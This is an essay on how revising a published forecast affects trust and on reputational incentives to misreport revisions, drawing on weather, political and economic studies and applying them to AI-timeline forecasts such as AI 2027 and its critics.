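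The students also used the revisions sensibly. Their own estimates depended at least seven times as much on Tuesday's forecast as on Monday's. When Tuesday's forecast was four inches, they closed 23% of schools if Monday's had been different and 9% if it had been the same. They apparently took the change as a sign of uncertainty and became more cautious.

In *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users' Trust*, Burgeno and Joslyn (2023) then repeated the task with 398 students and 130 pairs of forecasts, most of them unaltered records from a 2017 snowstorm. This time, revisions slightly raised trust. Each extra inch of difference between the two forecasts reduced the odds of a lower trust rating by about 8%, while each inch of error increased them by about 15%. Burgeno and Joslyn had preregistered the opposite prediction about revisions. They suggest that a changed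 forecast alerted the students to uncertainty.

So even in one laboratory, with the same basic task, a revision sometimes lowered trust and sometimes raised it. Errors lowered it every time.

### Why a reversal looks worse than a second step

After seeing a forecast change once, most people expect it to change again in the same direction. Hohle and Teigen (2018) call this the *trend effect* in *When probabilities change*.

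In an early demonstration, 62 students in Oslo read about an invented climate scientist whose latest forecast of sea level rise by 2100 was 40 cm. Half read that her previous forecast was 20 cm, and the other half read that it was 60 cm. When the students guessed what she would forecast ten years later, those who thought she had raised her forecast guessed 50 cm on average, and those who thought she had lowered it guessed 37 cm. The direction of her revision accounted for about 14% of the variation in their answers. Only 16% of the students expected her to keep her latest number.

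The students might have suspected that human experts revise too slowly, as Nordhaus found economic forecasters do. But in another experiment, 243 Americans behaved much the same way whether a scientist or a computer model made the forecasts. About 73% extended the scientist's trend, and 68% extended the computer's.

The trend effect can make a two-way revision look like a bigger mistake than a one-way revision of the same size. Suppose the climate scientist has gone from 20 cm to 40 cm and now revises by another 10 cm:

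| Her third forecast | Surprise for a reader who expected 40 cm | Surprise for a reader who expected 50 cm |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cm | 10 cm | 0 cm |
| 30 cm | 10 cm | 20 cm |

The first reader is right if 40 cm was a good mean forecast, because the expected revision to such a forecast is zero. The second reader thinks that a scientist who moves to 50 cm is making steady progress and that one who moves to 30 cm has lost her way. Yet her original forecast of 20 cm was much closer to 30 cm than to 50 cm.

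By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved about two and a half years later. A reader who extended that delay in the same proportion as the Oslo students did would have expected his next median to be in the spring of 2032. He instead published mid-2029, which was a year and a half earlier than his previous median, but the change would have seemed like almost three years to that reader.

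This explains why reversals might reduce trust, but it doesn't prove that they do. The closest test is Burgeno and Joslyn's first snow experiment. After inaccurate forecasts, average trust was 2.93 when the snowfall had continued the forecasts' trend and 2.86 when it had gone against the trend, a difference that could easily be chance. But the experiment tested snowfall that broke the trend, not a forecaster who reversed it. Few of the students extended the trend in their own estimates, perhaps because they were predicting snow rather than the forecaster's next announcement.

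A forecaster's first reversal may surprise readers the most. Hohle and Teigen found that readers who saw a probability rise from 60% to 70% expected it to rise further, but not if they also knew that it had been 70% before it was 60%. A forecaster who has already changed direction could therefore help her readers by showing her whole record with every update, since readers who see only her last two dates, as in a newspaper story, can easily imagine a trend.

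A revision can affect how readers judge a forecaster after the event. When a forecaster had lowered a probability from 50% to 40% and the event then happened, people judged her forecast less accurate than a single forecast of 40%, even though her earlier forecast had been closer to the truth.

### Backing down and changing a moral position

Some audiences think better of people who change their minds. *The self-presentational consequences of upholding one's stance in spite of the evidence* (John, Jeong and colleagues, 2019) reports five studies of people who "back down" when evidence shows they are wrong. The first used data from a pitch competition for entrepreneurs. Most entrepreneurs didn't back down, although investors were more impressed by those who did. Those who backed down may have been better in other ways too, so John and colleagues also ran experiments. Observers saw people who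 refused to back down as confident but unintelligent.

A forecaster who revises may therefore seem both less sure of herself and more intelligent, and which impression matters more depends on what her audience wants. These results need independent replication. In 2025, Harvard revoked the tenure of Francesca Gino, one of the paper's authors, after concluding that she had committed misconduct in other papers, which she denies.

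Audiences are harsher on leaders who change a moral position. *Hypocritical Flip-Flop, or Courageous Evolution?* (Kreps, Laurin and Merritt, 2017) reports fifteen studies with more than 5,000 participants. In the studies described by the University of Utah, participants judged politicians who had changed their minds about the death penalty or same-sex marriage after first giving either moral or practical reasons for their position. Participants thought those who had given moral reasons were more hypocritical, because people hear a moral position as a commitment that its holder shouldn't break.

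An arrival date is a factual claim, so revising it should draw less criticism than revising a moral position. But AI forecasters often combine the two. The November 2026 forecast also called for a slowdown in AI development. If the forecasters later push their dates further into the future, some readers may think they have abandoned a cause, even if they still want the slowdown just as much.

### Ranges and reasons

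A forecaster who sounds certain makes any later change more surprising. According to Kellogg Insight's *surprising role of surprise in hypocrisy*, the more certainty someone expresses in a position, the more hypocritical they seem if they later contradict it. That research concerns positions and behaviour rather than forecasts, but the 2023 snow experiment also supports expressing uncertainty. Half of the students in it also saw the probability of six or more inches of snow, which reduced the odds of a lower trust rating by about 20% and softened the penalty for errors.

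Probabilities helped only when they were reliable. In the first snow experiment of 2020, half of the students also saw probabilities, but heavy snow fell in half of the trials regardless of the stated chance. Those probabilities made no significant difference to trust.

Changing a published range can also reduce trust. *Trusting an uncertain forecaster*, a 2015 conference poster by Løhre, Teigen and Hohle, describes two experiments on climate forecasts. In the first, people trusted a scientist more if her range had narrowed between two reports than if it had widened. In the second, widening the range reduced trust when she lowered the bottom end but not when she raised the top. Readers may have taken a higher top end as a warning of greater danger and a lower bottom end as a sign of doubt. The difference in trust between the two kinds of widening narrowly missed statistical significance,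 and the poster gives no sample sizes.

This could be a problem for AI forecasters, since a forecaster who moves to a later date can be right to widen the range as well. Early dates are the alarming ones for AI, so readers might accept a range that extends towards earlier dates as a warning, but see one that extends towards later dates as a sign of confusion.

Explaining a revision seems to help less than one might hope. When Hohle and Teigen asked readers to consider why a forecast had changed, the readers still expected the trend to continue. Kreps and colleagues found some evidence that certain justifications made leaders look more courageous, but no less hypocritical. Fritz (2023) objects in *Understanding the Dangers of Mind Changes in Political Leadership* that such studies leave out details people normally use to tell a genuine change of mind from pandering.

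His objection is stronger for forecasts than for moral positions, because a forecaster can point to evidence that others can check. The snow experiments included no explanation for any change, so they can't show how much a good one would have helped.

### Neil Ferguson's two death figures

Audiences sometimes punish forecasters for revisions they never made. On 16 March 2020, Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London, and his colleagues published a report in which they estimated that the new coronavirus would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain if nobody did anything to slow the epidemic. In the same report, they projected fewer than 50,000 deaths under the strictest combination of policies, which included closing schools and social distancing by the whole population.

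The government announced a lockdown on 23 March. Two days later, Ferguson told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that with the new measures in place, deaths in the United Kingdom were unlikely to exceed 20,000.

Some commentators and news sites presented this as a dramatic retreat. On 26 March, Deborah Birx, who coordinated the White House's response to the virus, told reporters that Ferguson's group had adjusted its figure from 500,000 to 20,000. Ferguson replied the same day that his estimate of how deadly the virus was had not changed. If anything, he now thought it spread slightly more easily.

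The two figures answered different questions. Suppose a reader on 16 March had accepted both and given strict measures an even chance. Her overall expectation would have been

0.5 × 510,000 + 0.5 × 20,000 = 265,000

After the lockdown began, it would have fallen to 20,000, even though she had learned nothing new about the virus. The government's decision had settled which of the two forecasts applied.

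The figure of 20,000 turned out to be too low, since recorded deaths in British hospitals passed it on 25 April. But the people who reported a retreat had mostly concluded that Ferguson was too pessimistic.

AI forecasters could easily face the same confusion. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has based its dates on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows AI development. If governments do slow it and the group then publishes later dates, a journalist could compare those dates with "2027" and report that the forecasters had backed down.

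### From snow and politics to AI dates

The students in the snow experiments learned the outcome after every decision, between 24 and 130 times. The date of AGI's arrival isn't known yet, so readers of AI timelines lack the information that affected trust most. The closest comparison is the students' ratings before they learned how much snow had fallen. In 2020 a changed forecast lowered those ratings only a little, and in 2023 it raised them slightly. But the students knew they would learn the outcome the next day, while readers of AI timelines may wait for years and have little else to judge a forecaster by until then.

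Burgeno and Joslyn distinguish *calculative* trust, which depends on how good the forecasts are, from *relational* trust, which depends on the forecaster's intentions, and their experiments measured the calculative kind. After Kokotajlo's date moved, some readers questioned the *AI 2027* team's intentions, asking whether it had deliberately chosen a frightening year. The political studies come closer to addressing that suspicion, but the politicians in them had changed their moral positions, not their estimates.

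Lifland's account of the scenario's reception suggests that the title caused much of the trouble. He told AXRP that the reaction was mostly positive and much larger than he had expected, at about the 90th percentile of his forecast. But readers paid more attention to the timeline than the team had anticipated. Some focused on 2027 exactly, and others were annoyed that it wasn't the authors' median estimate. Lifland still thinks the attention did good overall, because many people came to believe that AGI could arrive soon.

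The team wrote two endings partly because they worried that a single ending would make them look surer than they were, but their title named a single year. The research on certainty and surprise suggests that this made later revisions more damaging to their credibility, although the title probably also helped the scenario reach so many people.

Lifland added that although the team's medians had moved later, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AGI was still around 2028 or 2029. Kokotajlo also still gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. A reader of January's headlines about a delay could easily have thought he had ruled out 2027.

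In the same interview, Lifland said that his and Kokotajlo's real timelines might already be somewhat shorter than their published ones, because of Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's growing revenue from its coding tool. This gave listeners a reason not to expect further delays, but most newspaper readers probably never heard it.

Lifland is describing how readers received his own work, and he has no survey of them. His account is good evidence of what the team noticed and regretted, but it can't show how many people trusted the team less after it revised its forecast.

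## How reputation changes what forecasters publish

A forecaster who knows how audiences react to revisions may publish a date she doesn't believe. She could reach the right estimate but report only part of the change, because a large revision would make her last forecast look bad. Readers would see the same small revision if she had instead anchored on that forecast and misjudged the new date. Economists have worked out when forecasters benefit from such misreporting, and a few have tested whether people do it.

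### Newcomers and established names

In *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, Prendergast and Stole (1996) consider a manager who keeps adjusting his investment in a project as he learns more about it. Able managers get more precise information. Outsiders can't see that information, so they judge his ability by how much he changes the investment.

A manager's first decision moves him away from a belief that everybody shared. A manager with precise information has good reason to move far from it, so a large move looks like skill, and managers exaggerate what they have learned. His later decisions move him away from his own past choices. A large change then suggests that those choices were mistakes, which an able manager would have made less often, so he changes too little even when the new information is good. If forecasters behave the same way, a forecaster's first published date will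 overreact to her evidence, and her later revisions will be too small.

Li (2007), in *Changing One's Mind when the Facts Change*, shows that a change of mind can also make someone look skilled. In Li's model, an adviser reports twice, and her second report draws on better evidence than her first. Suppose skilled advisers' evidence is right 70% of the time at first and 90% later, while mediocre advisers' is right 50% and then 60%. If everyone reports honestly, skilled advisers contradict themselves 34% of the time and mediocre ones 50%, so a change of mind suggests mediocrity. That gives mediocre advisers a reason to repeat their first report. But if they hide half of their changes, they contradict themselves only 25% of the time, less than the skilled advisers' 34%, so a change of mind becomes a sign of skill.

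For a mediocre adviser, repeating the first report is a gamble that earns her the best possible reputation if the report proves right and the worst if it proves wrong. Skilled advisers are less tempted because their second piece of evidence is so much better than their first. The gamble is most attractive when clients will pay far more for a star than for someone merely competent, and in those fields changing a report is a better sign of ability than repeating it. The result reverses if mediocre advisers improve faster than skilled ones, because both kinds then hide their changes of mind and the second report becomes useless.

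A client can remove the temptation by asking for a single report at the end, but she then loses the adviser's early evidence. Li finds this worthwhile when the client only needs to know which outcome is more likely. People who use AI timelines can rarely wait for a final report, because they must plan long before the evidence is complete.

### A five-year revision cut in half

*Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) gives the simplest account of why a forecaster benefits from understating a revision. Suppose everyone expects AGI in 2040, with a standard deviation of five years. A forecaster then finds private evidence that points to 2030, also with a standard deviation of five years. If both distributions are normal, she should weight them equally and forecast 2035.

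If she publishes 2035, readers who trust her can work out that her private evidence pointed to 2030. When AGI arrives, they will judge her skill by how close that date was to the actual one. She expects AGI in 2035, so she wants them to think her evidence pointed to 2035. To make them think so, she can publish 2037.5, halfway between 2035 and 2040, the date everyone already expected.

| She publishes | Readers infer that her evidence pointed to | Typical distance of that evidence from the actual date | Typical error for a reader who uses her date |
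|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 (honest) | 2030 | 6.1 years | 3.5 years |
| 2037.5 (understated) | 2035 | 3.5 years | 4.3 years |

She appears much better informed, while her readers' forecasts get worse. Their average squared error rises by half.

Readers may notice what she is doing and double her revisions. But then they would infer from 2037.5 that her evidence pointed to 2030, and she would have to publish 2038.75 to hide it. Each time readers correct for her shrinking, she has a reason to shrink the revision again. Marinovic and colleagues show that if she cares only about this kind of reputation, readers can trust her on the direction of her evidence but not its strength.

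A forecaster who expects AGI in 2035 can be tempted to publish a different date because readers try to judge the quality of her private evidence. If they only compared her published date with the outcome, 2035 would be her best choice. Scoring forecasts against outcomes therefore encourages honesty, but nobody can score AGI dates yet.

Competition for attention pushes forecasters the other way. Suppose many forecasters are in her position, each with her own private evidence, and those whose dates are right share a prize. In Marinovic and colleagues' model, she would move her forecast about 6.2 years instead of five and publish late 2033. That date is slightly less likely to be right, but she would share the prize with fewer rivals if it were. A forecaster who cares about both reputation and prizes publishes her honest estimate only if the two motives happen to cancel out.

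### Agreeing with whoever spoke first

Scharfstein and Stein (1990) argued that concern for reputation can make people copy one another. In their model, as Marinovic and colleagues describe it, two people make investment decisions in turn, and each wants to seem well informed. Skilled people tend to see the same evidence, so disagreement suggests that at least one of the two lacks skill.

An example shows how strong the pressure can be. Suppose each of two forecasters has a 50% chance of being skilled. All skilled forecasters see the same evidence, which is right three times out of four, and unskilled ones might as well toss a coin. If readers assume that both report honestly, they will give the second forecaster these chances of being skilled once they know the outcome:

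| | She was right | She was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She agreed with the first forecaster | 64% | 50% |
| She disagreed | 50% | 17% |

Agreeing with the first forecast is better for the second forecaster's reputation, whether she turns out to be right or wrong. To protect her reputation, she should therefore agree even when her own evidence contradicts that forecast. Once readers realize this, they learn no more from two matching forecasts than from the first alone.

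The evidence on real forecasters is mixed. Marinovic and colleagues cite two studies in which financial analysts exaggerated their private information, and one study of stock recommendations whose results fit herding. Other studies have found more herding among less experienced analysts, which is hard to reconcile with Prendergast and Stole's prediction that newcomers exaggerate. Herding also seems to increase with uncertainty and with how far ahead analysts forecast. If the same is true of AI forecasters, they should be especially prone to herding, because their forecasts are uncertain and long-range.

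### Do professionals hide their revisions?

Before the outcome is known, readers can partly judge a forecaster's skill from the pattern of her forecasts. For example, if able forecasters start close to the right answer and need only small revisions, a less able one could imitate them by revising her forecasts less than she thinks she should. *Why Are Professional Forecasters Biased?* (Ehrbeck and Waldmann, 1996) tested whether professionals imitate abler colleagues. If they do, their forecasts should be biased toward the pattern typical of accurate forecasters.

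Ehrbeck and Waldmann found that the forecasts were biased in directions typical of forecasters with large errors. This is the most direct evidence against the theory that forecasters understate revisions to look skilled, which predicts the opposite bias. They thought the result was more consistent with mistakes in judgement than with strategy. But it rules out only simple models in which forecasters imitate more able ones. Forecasters might still misreport for other reasons, such as wanting to stay near the consensus.

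Forecasters seem to hold back some revisions. The working paper *Lumpy Forecasts* (Baley and Turén, 2024) covers about 100 forecasters a year who predicted US annual inflation on Bloomberg between 2010 and 2019. New inflation figures came out every month, but the forecasters revised their predictions in only 43% of months, by a quarter of a percentage point on average. They were more likely to revise when their forecasts were far from the consensus, which Bloomberg displayed continuously, and their new forecasts were closer to it.

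Baley and Turén can reproduce this pattern in a model where forecasters update their beliefs correctly but face a fixed penalty for every published change and prefer to stay near the consensus. The penalty could be damage to their reputation, or just the work of preparing a new forecast. Consulting companies revised 1.4 times as often as universities, which suggests that the penalty varies with the employer but doesn't show what it consists of.

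A forecaster who smooths, publishing half of each change, produces positively correlated revisions, but one who holds back and then publishes her whole new estimate does not. In the Bloomberg data, the correlation between successive revisions was slightly negative, at −0.04, or −0.11 when Baley and Turén left out the months without a change. A critic who relies on the correlation test could therefore miss a forecaster who often publishes numbers she no longer believes.

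Their model also produces the pattern that Bordalo and colleagues interpreted as individual overreaction, even though its forecasters reason correctly. Some of that apparent overreaction may therefore come from how forecasters publish rather than how they think.

### Counting letters and peas

Falk and Zimmermann (2011), in *Preferences for Consistency*, tested whether people value consistency and whether others exploit this. They showed 64 participants two texts for a minute each and asked how many times the letter "e" appeared in each. Both texts contained 233, and everyone knew the two counts were equal. Another 32 participants then each chose one of two estimators for a third task, knowing only the gap between each estimator's two answers. They had a financial reason to pick the more accurate one, and the chosen estimator earned ten euros.

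Three quarters of the choosers picked the estimator whose answers differed less. Estimators whose answers differed by no more than five had about a 70% chance of being picked, compared with 22% for those whose answers differed by more than 31. A control group of 72 made the same estimates without anyone choosing between them.

| | No audience | Audience |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the two estimates | 53.8 | 17.3 |
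| Correlation between the two estimates | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| Correlation between a person's gap and her total error | 0.43 | Not significantly different from zero |

The choosers' rule made sense without an audience, because consistent people were more accurate, but it stopped working once an audience made almost everyone consistent. In *Consistency as a Signal of Skills* (2017), the version they published six years later, Falk and Zimmermann also conclude that consistency is associated with skill and that this leads people to act consistently.

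The letter experiment is only a partial guide to revisions, since nobody received new information between the two estimates. A second experiment in the 2011 paper is closer to a real revision because it supplied new information. Participants estimated the number of peas in a bowl that held 3,000. One group of 28 people wrote down an estimate, which the experimenter recorded in front of them. They then learned that an earlier group's average guess was 2,615, and could revise. Another 26 people looked at the bowl for about as long but gave no estimate until they had seen that average.

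About 28% of the people who had committed themselves finished within 300 peas of the hint, compared with 54% of the others. The committed group's final estimates were on average 512 peas further from the truth, so they earned less money. About 82% of them could have improved their first estimate by moving towards the hint.

Falk and Zimmermann attribute this to a desire to look consistent. But the first group may also have anchored on the number it wrote down, which the second group didn't have. A third group that wrote down its estimates privately would separate the two explanations. The letter experiment is better evidence about reputation because both of its groups wrote down two numbers and only the audience differed.

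The peer reviewers who abandoned their first scores could blame a technical error, but the people who counted peas couldn't. Falk and Zimmermann expect consistency to matter less when everyone can see that circumstances have changed, which may be why politicians work so hard to explain their changes of mind. AI forecasters can justify a revision by pointing to new models and measurements, but not when they are correcting a mistake in their own reasoning.

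### Hurricane tracks and the case for smoothing

Forecasters may also smooth their revisions for the sake of the people who use them. If a hurricane's predicted path moves away from a city and then back, officials may cancel an evacuation and have to order it a second time. The second order costs money, and fewer people may obey it.

Training slides from the National Hurricane Center (2012) describe the previous official forecast as "a strong constraint" on the next one. Forecasters normally change the forecast track in small steps, because making a big change and then reversing it, which they call "windshield wipering", can damage their credibility. The slides advise against sudden moves "unless you really, really have to".

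A simple calculation shows why this might be sensible. Suppose the best estimate of where a storm will come ashore typically moves 20 miles between forecasts and misses by 60 miles. A forecaster could publish the full estimate or close only half of the gap each time:

| | Full estimate | Half of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Typical revision | 20 miles | 12 miles |
| Revisions that reverse direction | 50% | 33% |
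| Typical error | 60 miles | 61 miles |
| Correlation between successive revisions | 0 | 0.5 |

Smoothing makes the forecast much steadier and only one mile less accurate, because the lag is small compared with the uncertainty about the storm. These figures are invented, and they don't measure how the Center's own smoothing affects its accuracy or the correlation of its revisions. They also assume that revisions follow a bell curve. In the rare case that the evidence moves the track by 150 miles at once, the smoothed forecast would be 75 miles behind when people most need an accurate one.

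Smoothing can even improve accuracy if a forecaster's raw estimates are noisy. The National Hurricane Center (2017) warned that computer models can swing widely from one run to the next for disturbances that have not yet become storms, partly because the models may start them in the wrong place. A forecaster who ignores some of those swings is still publishing what she believes, because she doesn't fully trust each new run.

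If a forecaster publishes only part of each change in her estimate, she has to choose one amount of smoothing for everyone. A ferry company may need an hour to change its plans and a hospital two days. The hospital can do its own smoothing by waiting until two forecasts agree, but the ferry company can't recover the full estimate unless it knows how much the forecaster held back. It could work this out if she always closed exactly half of the gap between her last forecast and her new estimate, but not if she also makes exceptions for changes she considers important.

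Publishing the full estimate is therefore better for users who know what they would lose from a change and can wait when they should. The students in the snow experiments showed some of this judgement by becoming more cautious when a forecast had changed. A smoothed forecast may be better for users who react to every number.

Forecasters can make small changes less disruptive by also publishing a range. The Center surrounds its predicted track with a cone. PreventionWeb's *Which hurricane models should you trust in 2025?* explains that the cone's width is based on the Center's average errors over the previous five years, and that the cone should contain about two thirds of the storm's actual positions. If the new track falls inside yesterday's cone, users can tell that the change was within the normal margin of error. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's 80% range for the Automated Coder contained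 all three medians he had published for that milestone since January. But AI forecasters can't base the width of their ranges on past errors about AGI, because there aren't any yet.

Smoothing would be harder to defend for AI timelines when the evidence changes a lot. If Lifland had published only half of his three-year revision in November 2026, readers would have thought they had about a year and a half longer than he believed.

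### Do short timelines spread more easily?

The forecasts that reach readers may not be typical. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, agrees with critics that coverage currently favours very short timelines. He thinks this emphasis makes sense because people need to act now only if AGI is coming soon. But he expects many people to conclude that forecasters confidently predicted an early arrival, and he expects conflict over this if AGI takes longer. He would like to see a scenario like *AI 2027* in which AGI arrives later.

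Other people give less flattering explanations for the focus on early dates. Surprising predictions attract attention, and a date two years away is more surprising than one thirty years away. People who expect AGI soon also have more reason to publicize their forecasts. One of Habryka's critics argued that even if focusing on early dates is useful, that isn't why they spread, so readers should first correct for the bias and then decide how much attention early dates deserve.

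Selection can mislead the public even if every forecaster is honest. Suppose nine forecasters have median dates for AGI of 2028, 2030, 2032, 2035, 2038, 2042, 2046, 2050 and 2060. The middle one is 2038. If only the three earliest become widely known, the public will think experts expect AGI around 2030.

*AI 2027* is the usual example of a short timeline that spread, but nobody can tell how much its date contributed, because it also had a dramatic story, a well-known co-author and an unusually elaborate website. Cotra's forecast, centred on the 2050s, was very influential among specialists, which suggests that an early date isn't necessary for that audience. Newspapers spread a later date when they covered Kokotajlo's revision in January 2026, perhaps because it reversed an alarming prediction, so surprise may matter more than an early date.

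Forecasters also face pressure to publish later dates. A forecaster who names 2027 may face ridicule in 2028, while a forecast of 2050 can't be proved too early for decades. One reader who worried that *AI 2027* was crying wolf predicted that by 2028 people would either have forgotten the scenario or be using its failure to dismiss other warnings about AI. Despite such criticism, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates earlier three times in 2026.

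Their reputation may even have made revising easier, since they had promised to move in both directions. A forecaster known for changing her mind can look stubborn when she leaves a forecast unchanged, and she may be tempted to revise more than her evidence warrants.

The evidence for each pressure on published AI dates is thin:

| Pressure | Likely effect | Evidence from AI forecasting |
|---|---|---|
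| Surprising dates attract attention | Readers mostly see early dates | The success of *AI 2027*, with no comparable scenario for later dates |
| Early dates fail publicly | Forecasters publish later dates | Hostile headlines and comments, but no sign that anyone changed a date because of them |
| Forecasters want to agree with colleagues | Dates move closer together | Lifland's account of his mid-2024 revision, which could also reflect what he learned from them |
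| Changing a published number is costly | Old dates stay up too long | The year in the title of *AI 2027*, and Lifland's remark that his real timeline might be shorter than his published one |

Company executives have a further motive. Marinovic and colleagues point out that managers who forecast their own firm's earnings may benefit if investors expect the firm to do well. An executive whose company is trying to build AGI may likewise benefit if investors think AGI is close, although this doesn't show that any particular executive has exaggerated.

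Economists can look for such misreporting by comparing anonymous surveys with signed ones, a method that Marinovic and colleagues discuss. AI researchers could do the same by asking forecasters for their dates and randomly assigning half of them to answer anonymously. If the signed dates were later on average, the likely cause would be fear of ridicule. If they were earlier, it would be a desire for attention. Signed dates that were closer together would suggest herding. A second survey a few months later could test whether forecasters who signed their first date revised it less than those who stayed anonymous.

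## Which criticisms of a revised forecast are fair

A forecast can be wrong even if the forecaster made no mistake. Naam thinks that data from inside OpenAI and Google contradict the best-known charts of AI progress, but he doesn't blame the people who drew the charts, because they didn't have that data at the time. A fair criticism has to name something the forecaster could have done better with what she knew. Critics can make seven main charges against revised AI forecasts, and some are much easier to prove than others.

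### Changing direction and moving too far

A change of direction is not evidence of a mistake. To test whether a forecaster swings too much, a critic needs a long series of her probabilities. Showing a double standard may take less evidence. If she accepts one kind of study when it favours her new date and dismisses the same kind when it doesn't, the criticism is fair.

Critics have reason to check whether the AI Futures group weighed similar evidence consistently. In July 2025, Lifland moved his date later, partly because of evidence that AI tools slowed programmers down. In August 2026, he and his colleagues gave little weight to METR's finding of only a small speed-up, and Kokotajlo treated the bottom of METR's range as roughly the lowest plausible value. The forecasters cited METR's own warning that its figures were too low, so a critic would have to show that the same flaw affected the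 earlier evidence.

Moving too far on thin evidence is a more serious fault, but it is hard to prove without the forecaster's old probabilities. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, now thinks self-improving AI is more likely to become possible in 2027, whereas he used to think 2028 was more likely. He relied partly on a new test of research taste that compares AI with 24 human experts on eight tasks. The test covers designing experiments and reading the results, but not choosing the problem.

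Whether eight tasks justify moving Clark's date by a year depends on the probabilities he had given to each year. If he had given 2028 a 30% chance and 2027 a 25% chance, evidence just over 1.2 times as probable if 2027 is right as if 2028 is right would be enough to reverse their order. If he had given them 40% and 10%, the evidence would need to be more than four times as probable. A critic who knows only the two years can't tell how strong the evidence needed to be.

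Lifland and Kokotajlo saw an evaluation by the same testing group, P-Zero Research, before its release, and their response is easier to judge. Lifland's model includes a figure for how fast AI's research taste improves, which he raised from 2.1 to 2.3. Kokotajlo left his at 3 because it was already higher than Lifland's and Halstead's.

### Was the model fitted to the answer?

The most detailed attack on the *AI 2027* forecast came in June 2025 from titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name. One version of the group's model extended METR's time horizon into the future until it was long enough for a Superhuman Coder. The forecasters gave a 45% weight to the possibility that growth would be faster than exponential. In that case the first doubling took 4.5 months, and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for infinitely many doublings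 is then finite:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite in less than four years, whatever its length today. titotal pointed out that even an AI limited to tasks lasting a nanosecond would become a superhuman coder before the end of 2029. The authors replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also assume a longer first doubling time, because they think how easily the horizon doubles depends on how capable the AI already is.

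This answers the nanosecond example, but titotal also had a broader objection. METR's data had only 11 points, and two quite different curves fitted them about equally well. By 2030 one curve reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The authors agreed that many curves fit the data. They defended theirs by arguing that an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length should have an infinite horizon, and that only faster-than-exponential growth can get there in a finite time. Whether or not that argument is right, their curve depended on it much more than on the measurements.

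titotal also ran the model backwards and found that it implied AI had been *slowing* research in 2022. The cause was a mistake in the code. The model assumed that AI sped up research by a factor of 1.1 at the start and 8.5 once a Superhuman Coder arrived. For the halfway point, the code took the geometric mean of those two factors:

√(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06

Lifland had meant to average the *gains*, 0.1 and 7.5, and then add one:

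1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87

The code had therefore overstated how much AI would help along the way. Fixing this was the main correction prompted by titotal's critique, and it delayed the median by about nine months. The group also fixed problems that another critic, Peter Johnson, pointed out, and a few it found itself. Together, the corrections moved the median with Lifland's inputs from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a Superhuman Coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The group paid both critics $500.

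So the model contained a serious error, but that does not show that the forecasters altered it to fit a conclusion. To prove that, a critic would need to show that they changed inputs after seeing the resulting dates, and that the changes favoured the date they already believed. The evidence is mixed. Kokotajlo had moved his own median to 2028 largely because of the modelling, and the group accepted corrections that made its scenario look less likely. But Lifland conceded that he had probably tuned the inputs to his existing beliefs to some extent, and that having so many adjustable inputs was a reason to distrust the forecast.

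The group's write-up made it harder to see that the simulation used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves. It presented a curve fitted to AI scores on RE-Bench, with an 80% range of early 2026 to early 2027 for reaching top human performance. The simulation didn't use that range, and Lifland's chosen range ran from September 2025 to January 2031. titotal called the presentation a falsehood, then withdrew the word after finding the chosen dates in a table, but still thought it was misleading.

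Letting other people set a model's inputs is a simple way to measure how much it depends on its authors' beliefs. In the original write-up, the group's own inputs gave medians of 2027 and 2028, while those of FutureSearch, a separate forecasting team, gave 2032. Readers should therefore treat the model's date mainly as the forecasters' judgement, worked out consistently, and only partly as a measurement of a trend.

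### Changing a forecast without saying so

A critic can prove that a forecaster revised a forecast without announcing it by comparing two dated copies of the same page. While titotal was writing a critique of the model, Lifland put a new version on the website without announcing it. Its predicted dates were generally a year or two later. He apologized for "quietly updating" the forecast and said the group was planning an announcement.

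The criticism was fair because the scenario was reaching a huge audience at the time, and the silence let the group avoid some awkward questions, whether or not anyone intended that. Lifland handled a smaller revision better. He first replied that titotal's points would not significantly change the group's overall median. When he later thought they might, he added a note next to the original sentence so that readers could see both.

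The group also published a graph that plotted METR's measurements against a rising curve. Scott Alexander described the curve as the scenario's prediction, but no version of the model had produced it. Lifland compared it with real model runs, agreed that it wasn't representative and apologized. The choice of curve made a difference when Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario in February 2026. Time horizons had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run that matched the scenario's dates, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the graph.

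Critics sometimes accuse a forecaster of hiding a change to the milestone or the assumptions when the forecaster made it openly. An open change deserves a milder complaint. When the group stated in August 2026 that its dates assumed no deliberate slowdown, readers could fairly object that it had been vague earlier, but not that it had hidden the change.

### A headline date with no probability

A critic who says a headline date overstates a forecast should compare what readers infer from the date with what the forecaster believes. For example, the critic could show people the title and front page of *AI 2027* and ask what chance they think the authors gave to 2027. If most answered 80%, the criticism would be fair even though every statement on the page was accurate. Nobody seems to have run this test.

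On AXRP, Lifland said that a vague story is more likely to come true, but a detailed one gives people a specific hypothesis to examine, even if it is unlikely. This is a good defence of the scenario's many details but a weaker one of its title, because the team could have put a probability beside the year without making the story any vaguer. The criticism of the authors is therefore partly fair, but that doesn't excuse the newspapers that compared a mode with a median.

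Companies can be even vaguer about how likely they think a forecast is. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* couldn't establish how likely Anthropic thought its prediction was. Some of Anthropic's statements, such as those beginning "we expect", sounded like a probability above 50%, but others didn't. If early 2027 passes without the predicted AI, Anthropic could say it had only described a possibility.

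### Following other forecasters

A critic who faults a forecaster for moving towards her colleagues' views needs to show that she gave those views more weight than they deserved, or that she presented a borrowed view as independent evidence. The move alone does not justify criticism, because forecasters should learn from one another.

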